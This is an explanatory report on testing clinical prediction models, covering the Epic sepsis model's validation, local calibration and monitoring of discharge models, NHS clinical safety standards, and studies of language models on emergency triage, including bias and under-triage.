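Forecasts for small specialist wards benefit less from adding up patients. In *Early predicting of hospital admission using machine learning algorithms*, Antczak, Montgomery and colleagues (2026) forecast daily admissions at an Australian hospital that admitted about 54 patients a day, fewer than one of them to neurology. Their best forecast of the daily total was off by an average of 6.6 patients, and all the models underestimated sudden surges, which may be when beds run out.

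Earlier warning also does not guarantee shorter waits. In *Do Machine Learning-Guided Proactive Full Capacity Protocols Mitigate Emergency Department Overcrowding?*, Aram, Vural and colleagues (2026) simulated a hospital that opened hallway beds and brought in extra nurses when a model predicted crowding six hours ahead. The department spent less time above its crowding threshold than when it reacted to crowding as it happened, but waiting times and length of stay did not change significantly.

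### Whether nurses catch the rare errors

If doctors see an admission forecast while deciding about a patient, a nurse who disagrees with it could save a life without measurably improving average accuracy. Suppose 20 of the 46,912 Mount Sinai patients would have died if sent home, the model rated all 20 unlikely to be admitted, and nurses spotted 15 of them. Counting those 15 as correct forecasts would raise accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, about a tenth of the study's margin of error.

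Using admission as the target could even cause these catches to be scored as mistakes. If the doctor also overlooked the danger and sent the patient home, the nurse's "yes" would count as a false alarm and the model's "no" as correct. Agreement rates like those in the TriageGO evaluation would not reveal the problem either.

A hospital would have to follow patients after they left. It could record each nurse's forecast before the nurse saw the model's, then link every visit to deaths and emergency readmissions, including those at other hospitals. Researchers have done such linking before. *Ambulatory Follow-up and Outcomes Among Medicare Beneficiaries After Emergency Department Discharge* covers 6.7 million visits that ended in discharge, after which 1.4% of patients died and 9.4% were hospitalized within 30 days.

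The most informative cases would be patients the doctor sent home after the nurse had predicted admission and the model had predicted discharge. Suppose there were 2,000 of them and six died within a week, compared with 14 of 28,000 patients for whom both nurse and model had predicted discharge. The nurses would have identified a group with six times the death rate. But with only six deaths, the true rate in that group could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.65%, so the hospital would need more data to judge how much risk such disagreements indicate. Doctors who had not seen either forecast would also have to review the deaths, since some very ill patients choose to die at home.

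Asking nurses how sure they are would help. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses did worse than a simple score overall but better when they were confident. Mount Sinai asked nurses only for a yes or no, so a strong suspicion and a guess were recorded the same way. For its planned live test, the hospital group has named boarding time, patient flow and efficiency as outcomes, and all three could improve even if patients who needed a bed were sent home.

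## The Epic sepsis model and why hospitals test models on their own patients

Mount Sinai's researchers built their own admission model and tested it on visits by Mount Sinai patients. However, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplies their electronic health records, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a US government brief on a 2024 survey. These hospitals start with accuracy figures measured on other hospitals' patients.

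The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case in which those figures did not hold up. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. The model rescores ward patients every 15 minutes and prompts staff to check those with high scores. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed it by the time researchers at the University of Michigan tested it and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis patients. Although the model does not advise on whom to admit or send home, admission models can fail in the same ways.

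### The test at Michigan Medicine

Epic Systems released the model in 2018, after developing it on 405,000 patient encounters, and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%), and the AUC was 0.63. With a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

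Doctors had already given antibiotics in time to most of the 843 sepsis patients the alerts flagged. They had not promptly treated the other 183, so staff would have checked about 38 patients for each one who might benefit. That could still be worthwhile if late treatment is more than about 37 times as bad as a needless check, but this comparison assumes that nurses keep responding after dozens of false alarms.

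In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains why the team found lower accuracy than Epic had reported. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

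A later study looked more closely at this timing problem in 77,000 hospitalized adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). When the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. For predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for suspected serious infection, it was 0.53, barely better than guessing. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflected the clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

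Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies and reports an AUC of 0.65. Michigan's poor result was therefore not unusual, though some hospitals matched Epic's own results.

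### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

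Epic was right that each hospital has to choose its own threshold. But with a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more sepsis patients than the two-thirds it already missed, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

Epic had started work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the study came out, and released it in 2022. The new version uses gradient boosting. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic also switched to Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it on patients.

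The second version of the Epic sepsis model is clearly better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the second version to its own past patients. The first version, running silently at the same hospitals, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

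| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that finds 60% of sepsis patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The thresholds are the strongest argument for local testing. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of its sepsis patients, and the screen would not have shown the mistake.

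Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and found an AUC of 0.89. At the best-balanced threshold, the model identified 82% of sepsis patients but flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. Dutta and colleagues also cite a 2025 test by Currey and Tarabichi in one emergency department, where the AUC was 0.90 for the second version and 0.77 for the first.

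Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version of its sepsis model in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the first. There is little evidence that either version saves lives. In one before-and-after study of an alert that used the first version, the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44%, but Dutta and colleagues warn that this may be because staff began to diagnose milder cases.

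### Why the lesson applies to admission models

An admission model learns from the same kind of records, which contain many signs of what doctors already think. The London bed forecast relied on consultations with specialists, much as the sepsis model relied on signs that doctors had begun to act. Admission also varies between hospitals at least as much as sepsis does, since it depends on free beds, payment rules and the doctor on duty. Ashour and El-Banna did not pool the results of admission models because the results differed so much.

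The sepsis studies can also undercount the patients a model misses, a weakness that matters even more for discharge. Under Sepsis-3 as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics, so someone whom both the model and the doctors overlooked doesn't count as a miss. A test of a discharge model likewise undercounts misses unless the hospital includes deaths that happen elsewhere.

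### Choosing the decision and checking the inputs

A hospital might want to buy a discharge model for adults with infections such as pneumonia. Near the end of the emergency visit, the model estimates the risk that the patient will die or need intensive care within seven days of going home. It recommends discharge if the estimated risk is below 2%.

Before it looks at any results, the hospital should write down which decision the model will inform and how it defines the harm. Admitting patients above a 2% risk threshold means treating a harmful discharge as 49 times as bad as a needless admission, and the hospital's doctors may disagree with that. If doctors have always admitted certain patients, such as transplant recipients, the hospital also has to list them as patients the model does not cover. Defining the harm first prevents anyone from later picking the definition that makes the model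 look best. In the Massachusetts test, the same model had AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three official definitions of sepsis.

The next step is to check when each input becomes available. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 2:00, the doctor decides at 3:00, and the result arrives at 3:10. If the database files the result under 2:00, a test on old records will give the model a result it would not have had when the doctor decided. Diagnosis codes that staff enter after the visit cause the same problem on a larger scale. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an editorial, points out that validation on past records can't show whether the inputs exist at the point of care.

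Orders for cultures or antibiotics need a different check, because they are available in time for the prediction but reveal the doctor's opinion. The hospital can rerun the test without them. If the AUC drops from 0.86 to 0.70, for example, much of the model's apparent performance came from the judgment of the doctors it is supposed to advise.

Missing values also need a rule. Mass General Brigham's software took a blank oxygen entry to mean the patient was breathing room air. This makes sense where nurses fill in the field only for patients on oxygen, but it would be dangerous where they sometimes forget. Epic advises ignoring the second version's first-hour scores if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so the model had no usable score for them in time. The imagined discharge model should likewise give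 no advice until the results it needs have arrived.

### Local past patients, calibration and subgroups

The hospital then runs the model on its own past patients, using one prediction per patient, made at the time of the decision. The way researchers count predictions greatly affects the measured accuracy. For the second version of the sepsis model at Michigan, 13% of patients who crossed the threshold went on to have sepsis, but only 2% of individual scores above it came within four hours of sepsis.

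The AUC also depends on the mix of patients. In Massachusetts it was 0.89 overall, but 0.75 among patients whom doctors admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended in discharge, and many of these patients were easy to tell apart from the sick ones. A discharge model should be tested on patients whom doctors are unsure about discharging, because doctors don't need advice on the obvious cases.

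Suppose the hospital finds 4,500 past patients with infections who went home, and 100 of them died or needed intensive care within a week. The model had predicted 50. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the model gives each patient one of only three predicted risks.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Harm predicted | Harm observed | Observed risk | Recalibrated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3,000 | 15 | 30 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
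| 1.5% | 1,000 | 15 | 30 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 4.0% | 500 | 20 | 40 | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The model ranks the three groups correctly but halves their risks. Recalibration corrects its predictions without changing what it has learned about individual symptoms:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the old prediction and p′ is the new one. The intercept a moves all predictions up or down, and the slope b spreads them out or pulls them together. In this case b can stay at 1, and setting a to about 0.72 makes the predicted total match the 100 patients harmed. A prediction of 1.5% has a log-odds of −4.18. Adding 0.72 gives −3.46, or about 3%.

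The correction changes the advice for the 1,000 people in the middle group. The original model would have recommended discharging them, although their real risk was above the hospital's limit. If recalibration is not enough, the hospital or vendor can re-estimate some of the model's weights or add new inputs, which *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* calls revision and extension. Any corrected model needs another test on patients whose data was not used to correct it.

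A model can be well calibrated overall but badly wrong for one subgroup. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 patients in the lowest-risk group are over 80, and 12 of them came to harm. Their risk is 4%, compared with 0.7% for the other 2,700. Twelve is a small number of cases, but it is enough to make a true risk below 2% unlikely. The hospital should exclude patients over 80 from the model's use or have the model corrected for them, then repeat the check by sex, race, language and main illness.

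All 4,500 of these patients went home because a doctor thought it was safe, so, as in the pneumonia project, the records cannot show how additional discharges would turn out.

### The silent trial and a limited start

In a silent trial, the model runs on live patients while clinicians cannot see its output. For the Massachusetts silent trial, the team first matched each input to its local equivalent and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored every patient in nine hospitals every 15 minutes, and the results covered 198,494 encounters. The researchers calculated in advance how many patients they needed and checked their automatic sepsis labels against 35 patient records.

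They also plotted the AUC for each week and saw no drift (a change in performance as patients, tests or habits change). That is reassuring, but the trial did not cover the winter, and a discharge model for infections should run silently through at least one.

For the imagined hospital, the silent trial is the first test of the actual data connections. It might show that one laboratory's results arrive too late, or that the model gives no advice for a third of patients at night. Suppose doctors send home 1,000 patients whom the model would also have sent home. If the recalibrated risk estimate of 1% is right, about 10 of them would be expected to come to harm, and 20 would be a reason to stop. The trial cannot show how doctors respond to the advice, because they never see it.

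The hospital should first introduce the model's advice in one department, perhaps on weekdays only, when a senior doctor is present and a nurse can phone each patient the next day. Doctors would record their own plan before seeing the advice, as in the Maastricht trial. This would identify the patients who go home only because of the model, a group the earlier tests could not assess. If 150 such patients went home without harm, the rule of thumb for zero events would put the upper limit of the risk at 2%. Until then, the hospital has little basis for extending the model to other departments.

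### Monitoring and switching off

*From Algorithm to Bedside* lists changes in coding, laboratory equipment, patients and medical practice as causes of drift. Some of these changes appear in the inputs immediately, long before anyone can count deaths. The hospital should therefore check the share of missing values and the average prediction every day, and missed cases over longer periods.

Counts of missed cases are hard to interpret because such cases are rare. Suppose 250 patients a month go home on the model's advice, each with a 1% risk of harm. The hospital expects 2.5 cases a month, but chance alone would produce five or more in about one month in nine. In three months it expects 7.5 cases, and chance alone would produce 15 or more in only about one quarter in a hundred. But if the real risk doubled, the quarterly count would reach 15 only about half the time, so doctors should also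 review each case individually.

Overrides also need careful interpretation. If doctors reject the advice more often than before, they may have noticed a fault, or new staff may not trust the software. If they almost never reject it, they may have stopped checking. The hospital has to compare patients' outcomes when doctors followed the advice with outcomes when they didn't, and ask doctors for a short reason when they reject it.

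Before launch, a hospital should write down the limits that will trigger action, while nobody has yet worked to defend the results. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example with a quarterly review and a new validation if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the frequency of the outcome shifts by more than 10%. An AUC limit would not have caught the halved risks in the example above, so the hospital in that example needs other limits too.

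| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| 15 or more patients harmed in a quarter after discharge on the model's advice | Switch off |
| A death that reviewers attribute to the advice | Switch off until the review is complete |
| A required input missing for over 5% of patients in a day | Withhold advice until fixed |
| Observed harm above 2% in any age or language group | Exclude that group |
| Average prediction 25% higher or lower than in the silent trial | Recheck calibration within a week |

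These numbers are illustrative, and a smaller hospital would need longer periods. One named person must have the authority to switch the model off at night or on a weekend, and staff must be able to work without it. The four health systems in the 2026 study could not test both versions of the sepsis model silently because they relied on the alerts for patient care.

### When the model changes the results

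Monitoring gets harder once doctors act on the model's advice. For example, if doctors follow its advice against discharge and admit the 1,000 patients with a recalibrated risk of 3%, and treatment cuts the number harmed from 30 to 10, their predicted risk will look three times too high on a calibration chart. If the hospital then lowers the predictions to 1%, the model will advise sending the next 1,000 such patients home, and 30 of them will be harmed.

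A sepsis alert can also make the model look more accurate than it is. A nurse sees the alert, and the doctor orders a culture and antibiotics as a precaution. Those orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert looks correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed from earlier years, which suggests that this effect did not inflate their results much. Their hospitals had also been using alerts from the first version of the model, so doctors had less reason to change their habits.

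For a discharge model, the simplest protection is to keep separate records for patients who went home and patients who stayed, and never to recalibrate the risk at home using patients who stayed. A hospital could also hide the model's advice for a random tenth of patients, which shows whether the model still helps and guards against self-fulfilling predictions. Few hospitals take precautions like these. Balcarcel and colleagues note that even TRIPOD+AI, the main reporting guideline for prediction models, doesn't require researchers to describe how predictions and the resulting treatment might affect a model's later performance.

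### Hazard logs and safety cases in England

The NHS in England has a standard procedure for collecting such evidence. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organizations that use it. Both standards date from 2009, and their current versions date from 2018. A clinical safety officer is responsible for the process. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer's work may include running hazard workshops, judging whether the evidence shows that staff have reduced or accepted each risk, and reviewing the hazard log and the safety case report.

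A hazard log lists what could go wrong and what the organization has done about it. For the imagined discharge model, one entry might describe a late blood result that makes a very ill patient look safe to send home. The entry would give the cause (a slow laboratory connection), the possible harm (death at home), the control (no advice until the result arrives) and the evidence that the control works (the silent trial). It would also rate the remaining risk and name the person responsible. The hospital uses these entries to build the argument in its safety case. Writing the safety case forces the hospital to notice hazards for which it has no evidence, although a long safety case can still make a weak argument.

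NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the official entry for DCB0129, still listed the standard as active in August 2026. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" DCB0129 and its companion standard, DCB0160, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from software suppliers. A public consultation on revising the standards closed on September 11, 2026. In earlier focus groups, participants wanted the standards to stay mandatory but said the standards neglect AI and are too weakly enforced.

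*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* describes this kind of work on the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The researchers used AMLAS, a method that links each hazard in the care of patients to a safety requirement for the machine-learning part. They defined four dangerous dosing situations with clinical experts and compared the model's recommendations with doctors' past decisions, taken from intensive-care records. The model made fewer hazardous choices than the doctors in three situations, with no clear difference in the fourth. The researchers then retrained the model with penalties for hazardous choices, which made it safer without reducing its performance.

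This shows how a vague worry about safety can become a requirement engineers can test. But no patient received the recommended doses, and old records may leave out a good reason for a doctor's risky choice. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, adds requirements for the screen that staff see and describes plans to measure how quickly staff recognize an emergency and act. The tests will be simulated, so a safety case for live use would need further evidence.

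### How many hospitals test

American hospitals report testing their models more often than the sepsis case might suggest. In the 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The government brief gives higher figures for 2024, with 82% evaluating accuracy, 74% evaluating bias and 79% monitoring models after launch, but it counts hospitals that evaluated even a few of their models. It also reports that 71% had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% had done so for bias.

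These answers usually came from the hospital's chief information officer, and only 51% of hospitals responded. The survey didn't collect test results, so a hospital that answered yes could have done anything from running a yearlong silent trial to looking briefly at a vendor's chart. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, by contrast, says that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. Both this claim and the survey answers could be true if much of the reported monitoring is informal. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test locally, though their patients may differ most from those whose data the vendor used.

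## Language models tested on emergency triage

The local tests that hospitals run on sepsis and admission models rely on the same patient data always producing the same number. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give different answers to the same data. They are trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, so they can process a triage note as the nurse typed it and reply with a triage level and a reason. Researchers have tested them on tens of thousands of emergency records, and the best setups agree with nurses almost as well as nurses agree with one another. The studies provide much less evidence on how often these models under-triage the sickest patients.

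### What changes when a model reads free text

TriageGO takes a set list of inputs, such as heart rate and main complaint, and ignores everything else in the note. A language model can also use a remark that fits no field on the form, for instance that a patient's wife finds him confused. However, its answer may change with the wording, or even when the wording stays the same, because the software normally picks each word partly at random. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. In a reproducibility test, the models' output varied substantially in 23% of cases.

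A chatbot can also state that it is 90% sure, but it generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer. Benning and colleagues compared the models' stated confidence with how often the models were right. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, ranged from 0.099 to 0.355, and most of the models were overconfident. A model with an error of 0.355 that always claimed to be 90% sure would be right about 55% of the time.

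Developers can build in a real probability. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, describe a small model, based on Qwen3.5-9B, that runs on a laptop. The software adds a question with lettered options to the patient's data. It doesn't let the model write a reply, and instead reads the score ℓ that the model gives each letter:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

T is a constant that makes the probabilities more or less extreme. When T = 1 and "admitted" scores one point higher than "not admitted", the probability of admission is 73%.

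These probabilities are still poorly calibrated for real patients. MedJev ranked inpatients well by their risk of death, with an AUC of 0.926, but its predicted risks were off by an average of 29 percentage points. A two-parameter recalibration like the one in the previous section, fitted to 50 to 200 local patients, cut the error to less than one point. When predicting admissions at triage, MedJev had an AUC of 0.745, compared with 0.809 for a conventional model trained on local records. MedJev's results may also have been inflated because its developers had adapted it on notes from the same database as the test patients. A hospital with good local records therefore has little reason to use MedJev to forecast bed demand.

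A reply such as "level 3" also contains a value judgment. With a fixed model, the hospital can choose R, the number of times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and set the threshold to match. A language model's answer depends on an unstated R. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a way to infer it. The researchers ask the model in one query for the probability that a patient needs emergency care, and in separate queries for a recommendation. If the model refers nearly everyone above 20% and hardly anyone below, it behaves as though a miss were four times as bad as a needless referral (0.8 / 0.2). Two models with different values of R could estimate the same risks and still give opposite advice. The researchers also state R in some prompts, and a hospital could do the same to check whether the advice shifts as it should.

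### Nurses, experts and outcomes as the standard

Most studies score a language model against the triage level a nurse assigned, because every record contains one. HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) describes an early example, in which researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) tested a model on 10,000 pairs of visits with different Emergency Severity Index (ESI) levels. Healthcare Dive reports that the model, a general-purpose one of the time that was not tuned for medicine, picked the more urgent patient in 89% of pairs.

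Benning and colleagues also used the nurses' levels, but the models had to assign one of the five levels themselves. They measured agreement with the quadratic-weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the number of patients whom the nurse put in level i and the model in level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 16 models scored from 0.18 to 0.75. Only a model prompted to go through the triage steps in order reached 0.75, which is close to the agreement between human raters in other research. The prompt seemed to matter more than the size or design of the model, so a hospital has to test the exact prompt it will use. No model scored above 0.30 on deciding whether a patient belonged in the emergency department or an urgent care practice.

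The formula squares each difference, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. But it treats errors in both directions alike. A model that rates 100 patients as one level less urgent than they are scores about the same as a model that rates them as one level more urgent, though only the first leaves sick people waiting.

The Kaiser Permanente study found that the nurses' levels are also often wrong. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, adds that nurses there under-triaged patients who had recently been in intensive care 37% more often. A model scored on how well it matched those nurses would lose points for avoiding this error.

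Some researchers therefore ask senior clinicians to reread the notes without time pressure. This removes mistakes made in a rush, but the experts may tend to miss the same things as the nurses. Other researchers look at what happened to the patients later. Outcomes can reveal a danger that nobody noticed, but they also include patients whose danger no one could have recognized on arrival, and treatment may have prevented some of the harm.

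Suppose a nurse assigns triage level 4 to a man with indigestion, two experts who reread the note choose level 3, and he has a heart attack that evening. A model that answers 4 matches the nurse, one that answers 3 matches the experts, and one that answers 2 does best when judged by the outcome. With enough patients like him, a different model would rank first under each standard.

### A Hong Kong system that looks up past cases

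Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, scored the same models against both experts and outcomes. They used 236 visits made in 2023 to Princess Margaret Hospital in Hong Kong, which uses a five-level triage scale much like the ESI. The model was DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 and since replaced by newer versions. In a pilot, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about as well.

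Researchers tested DeepSeek-V3 alone and as part of a system that looks up guidelines and past cases before it assigns a triage level. The system summarizes the nurse's note, selects up to two sections of the Hong Kong triage guidelines, and predicts which specialty will treat the patient. It then searches 3,000 visits from 2024 for similar patients in the same age group and specialty. Finally, it derives one provisional level from the patient's risks, one from the guidelines and one from the past cases, and reconciles them into a single level with a written reason. The process takes about a minute per patient.

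The system matched the experts' triage level for 80.2% of patients, compared with 54.2% for the plain model. Its kappa with the experts' final levels was 0.90, about the same as the 0.89 between the two senior nurses who rated the cases. Some of this gain may reflect local triage habits, since the past cases come from the same hospital's records. Another hospital would need to build its own database and test the system again.

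The plain model had low accuracy but missed few sick patients, because most of its errors were over-triage. When Wong and Wong grouped the levels into immediate (1 and 2), urgent (3) and nonurgent (4 and 5), the plain model over-triaged 28.8% of patients and the retrieval system 12.7%. The plain model under-triaged only four patients and the retrieval system three.

Those seven errors differ in severity, which neither the accuracy nor the number of under-triaged patients shows. The published rates imply that the retrieval system rated three immediate patients as urgent, where the usual wait is about 32 minutes, and that the plain model rated four urgent patients as nonurgent, where the wait is about four hours.

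The researchers also checked what happened to the 226 patients who stayed to be seen. They classified 130 as high risk, meaning they were critically ill, were admitted to the hospital, or needed substantial treatment such as intravenous drugs.

| Result | Triage nurses | DeepSeek-V3 alone | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients in levels 1–3 | 117 of 130 | 122 of 130 | 124 of 130 |
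| High-risk patients in levels 4–5 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Low-risk patients in levels 1–3 | 18 of 96 | 30 of 96 | 19 of 96 |

The plain model disagreed with the experts on nearly half of the patients, but it missed five fewer high-risk patients than the working nurses did. That difference could be due to chance. The retrieval system's advantage over the nurses is more convincing, but it is based on seven high-risk patients whom the system identified and the nurses had put in the nonurgent group. The nurses identified no high-risk patients whom the system missed.

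Wong and Wong also combined both kinds of error in a harm index, which usually counts a high-risk patient placed in the nonurgent group twice as much as a low-risk patient placed in a more urgent group. The retrieval system scored 13.7 per 100 patients, the nurses 19.5 and the plain model 20.3. A weight of two is low for emergency care, and at any weight above 2.4 the plain model would have a lower harm score than the nurses.

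Only 13 of the 226 patients had a life-threatening course. The nurses and both versions of the model put none of the 13 in the nonurgent group, but with so few patients the true rate of this error could still be as high as 20%. Over-triage is common enough to measure in a few hundred patients, but measuring the most dangerous kind of under-triage would take many thousands.

### A language model and two doctors in Boston

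*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of language models with doctors on real emergency patients. It tested diagnosis rather than the assignment of triage levels, using the records of 79 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 (released in December 2024), its older GPT-4o and two internal medicine doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses at triage, at the emergency doctor's evaluation and at admission. Two other doctors scored the lists and could rarely tell which came from a model.

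With only the information from triage, o1 listed the right diagnosis or a very close one for 65.8% of patients, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the two doctors. Its lead over the better doctor shrank from 11 percentage points at triage to 4 at admission. *Science* published the study in April 2026, with "superhuman" removed from the title. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* gives the journal's triage figures, based on 76 patients, as 67% for o1 and 55% and 50% for the doctors, nearly the same as the earlier figures.

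This is good evidence that a language model can infer a lot from a short triage record. But that record included the nurse's note, triage level and presumptive diagnosis, so o1 was building on a nurse's work. Because all the patients went on to a ward or intensive care, the study also can't show whether o1 would recognize the one dangerous case among many patients with minor complaints, which is what triage requires. Brodeur and colleagues write that emergency decisions often center on triage, disposition and immediate treatment more than on an accurate diagnosis.

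In another part of the study, which comes closer to measuring under-triage, the researchers checked whether o1-preview, an earlier version, named the diagnoses a doctor must not miss in 18 teaching cases. From the triage information, it typically named 92% of them, which was not significantly better than the doctors. It had an advantage in average diagnostic quality, but was not clearly better at avoiding the errors that matter most for safety.

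Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, reported worse results after giving 21 models the facts of 29 published cases in stages. The models were good at the final diagnosis, but each failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses. The two studies' results may differ partly because a list can include the right diagnosis but omit other conditions that a doctor should rule out.

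Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, says the most obvious use of this technology is to catch doctors' mistakes early (Narang, 2026, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*). OpenAI has replaced o1 several times since the test. Newer models will probably diagnose better on average, but that doesn't guarantee fewer dangerous misses, so each version needs its own test.

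### One added detail in the record

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the strongest test of sensitivity to wording, which was run by Philip Jarrett and colleagues. They used emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess to pair patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, although only one of the two later deteriorated. Three open-source language models then chose which patient to prioritize. This is much harder than the UCSF task, where the two patients had different triage levels. With neutral records, all three models still did well above chance at picking the patient who would deteriorate.

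The researchers then added one detail to that patient's record and asked again. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that they ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harm with every model at both hospitals. In up to 9.4% of comparisons, it switched the model's choice from the patient who later deteriorated to someone in less danger. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

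Stigmatizing phrases did more damage than neutral ones in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Not all of that difference comes from tone, because the phrases sometimes state different facts. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A nurse would rightly treat these as different patients, but someone who injected heroin today is, if anything, at higher risk of infection or overdose, which makes a lower priority harder to defend.

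Fixed models can have the same problem. The Mount Sinai admission model uses the number of earlier visits and the nurse's notes, so a label could change its forecast. With a readable model like the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia, a doctor could at least find the term for earlier visits and remove it. A language model has no such term, so the hospital has to add and remove details and check how the output changes.

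The lack of a consistent effect from race seems to conflict with an earlier study, but the two studies tested different things. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias, Potential for Misdiagnosis* describes the earlier study, from 2025, which gave nine AI programs 1,000 emergency cases and changed only details such as race, income or housing. That study checked whether the advice changed when the symptoms did not, while Jarrett and colleagues checked whether a change hurt the patient who later deteriorated.

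A patient's sex can greatly change a language model's triage advice. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) tested three models from 2026 on patients with the same headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, varying only age and sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred 96.7% of young men to the emergency room but only 6.7% of young women. The figures were 66.7% and 6.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23.3% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The gap disappeared at age 65. The developers of all three models have since released newer ones.

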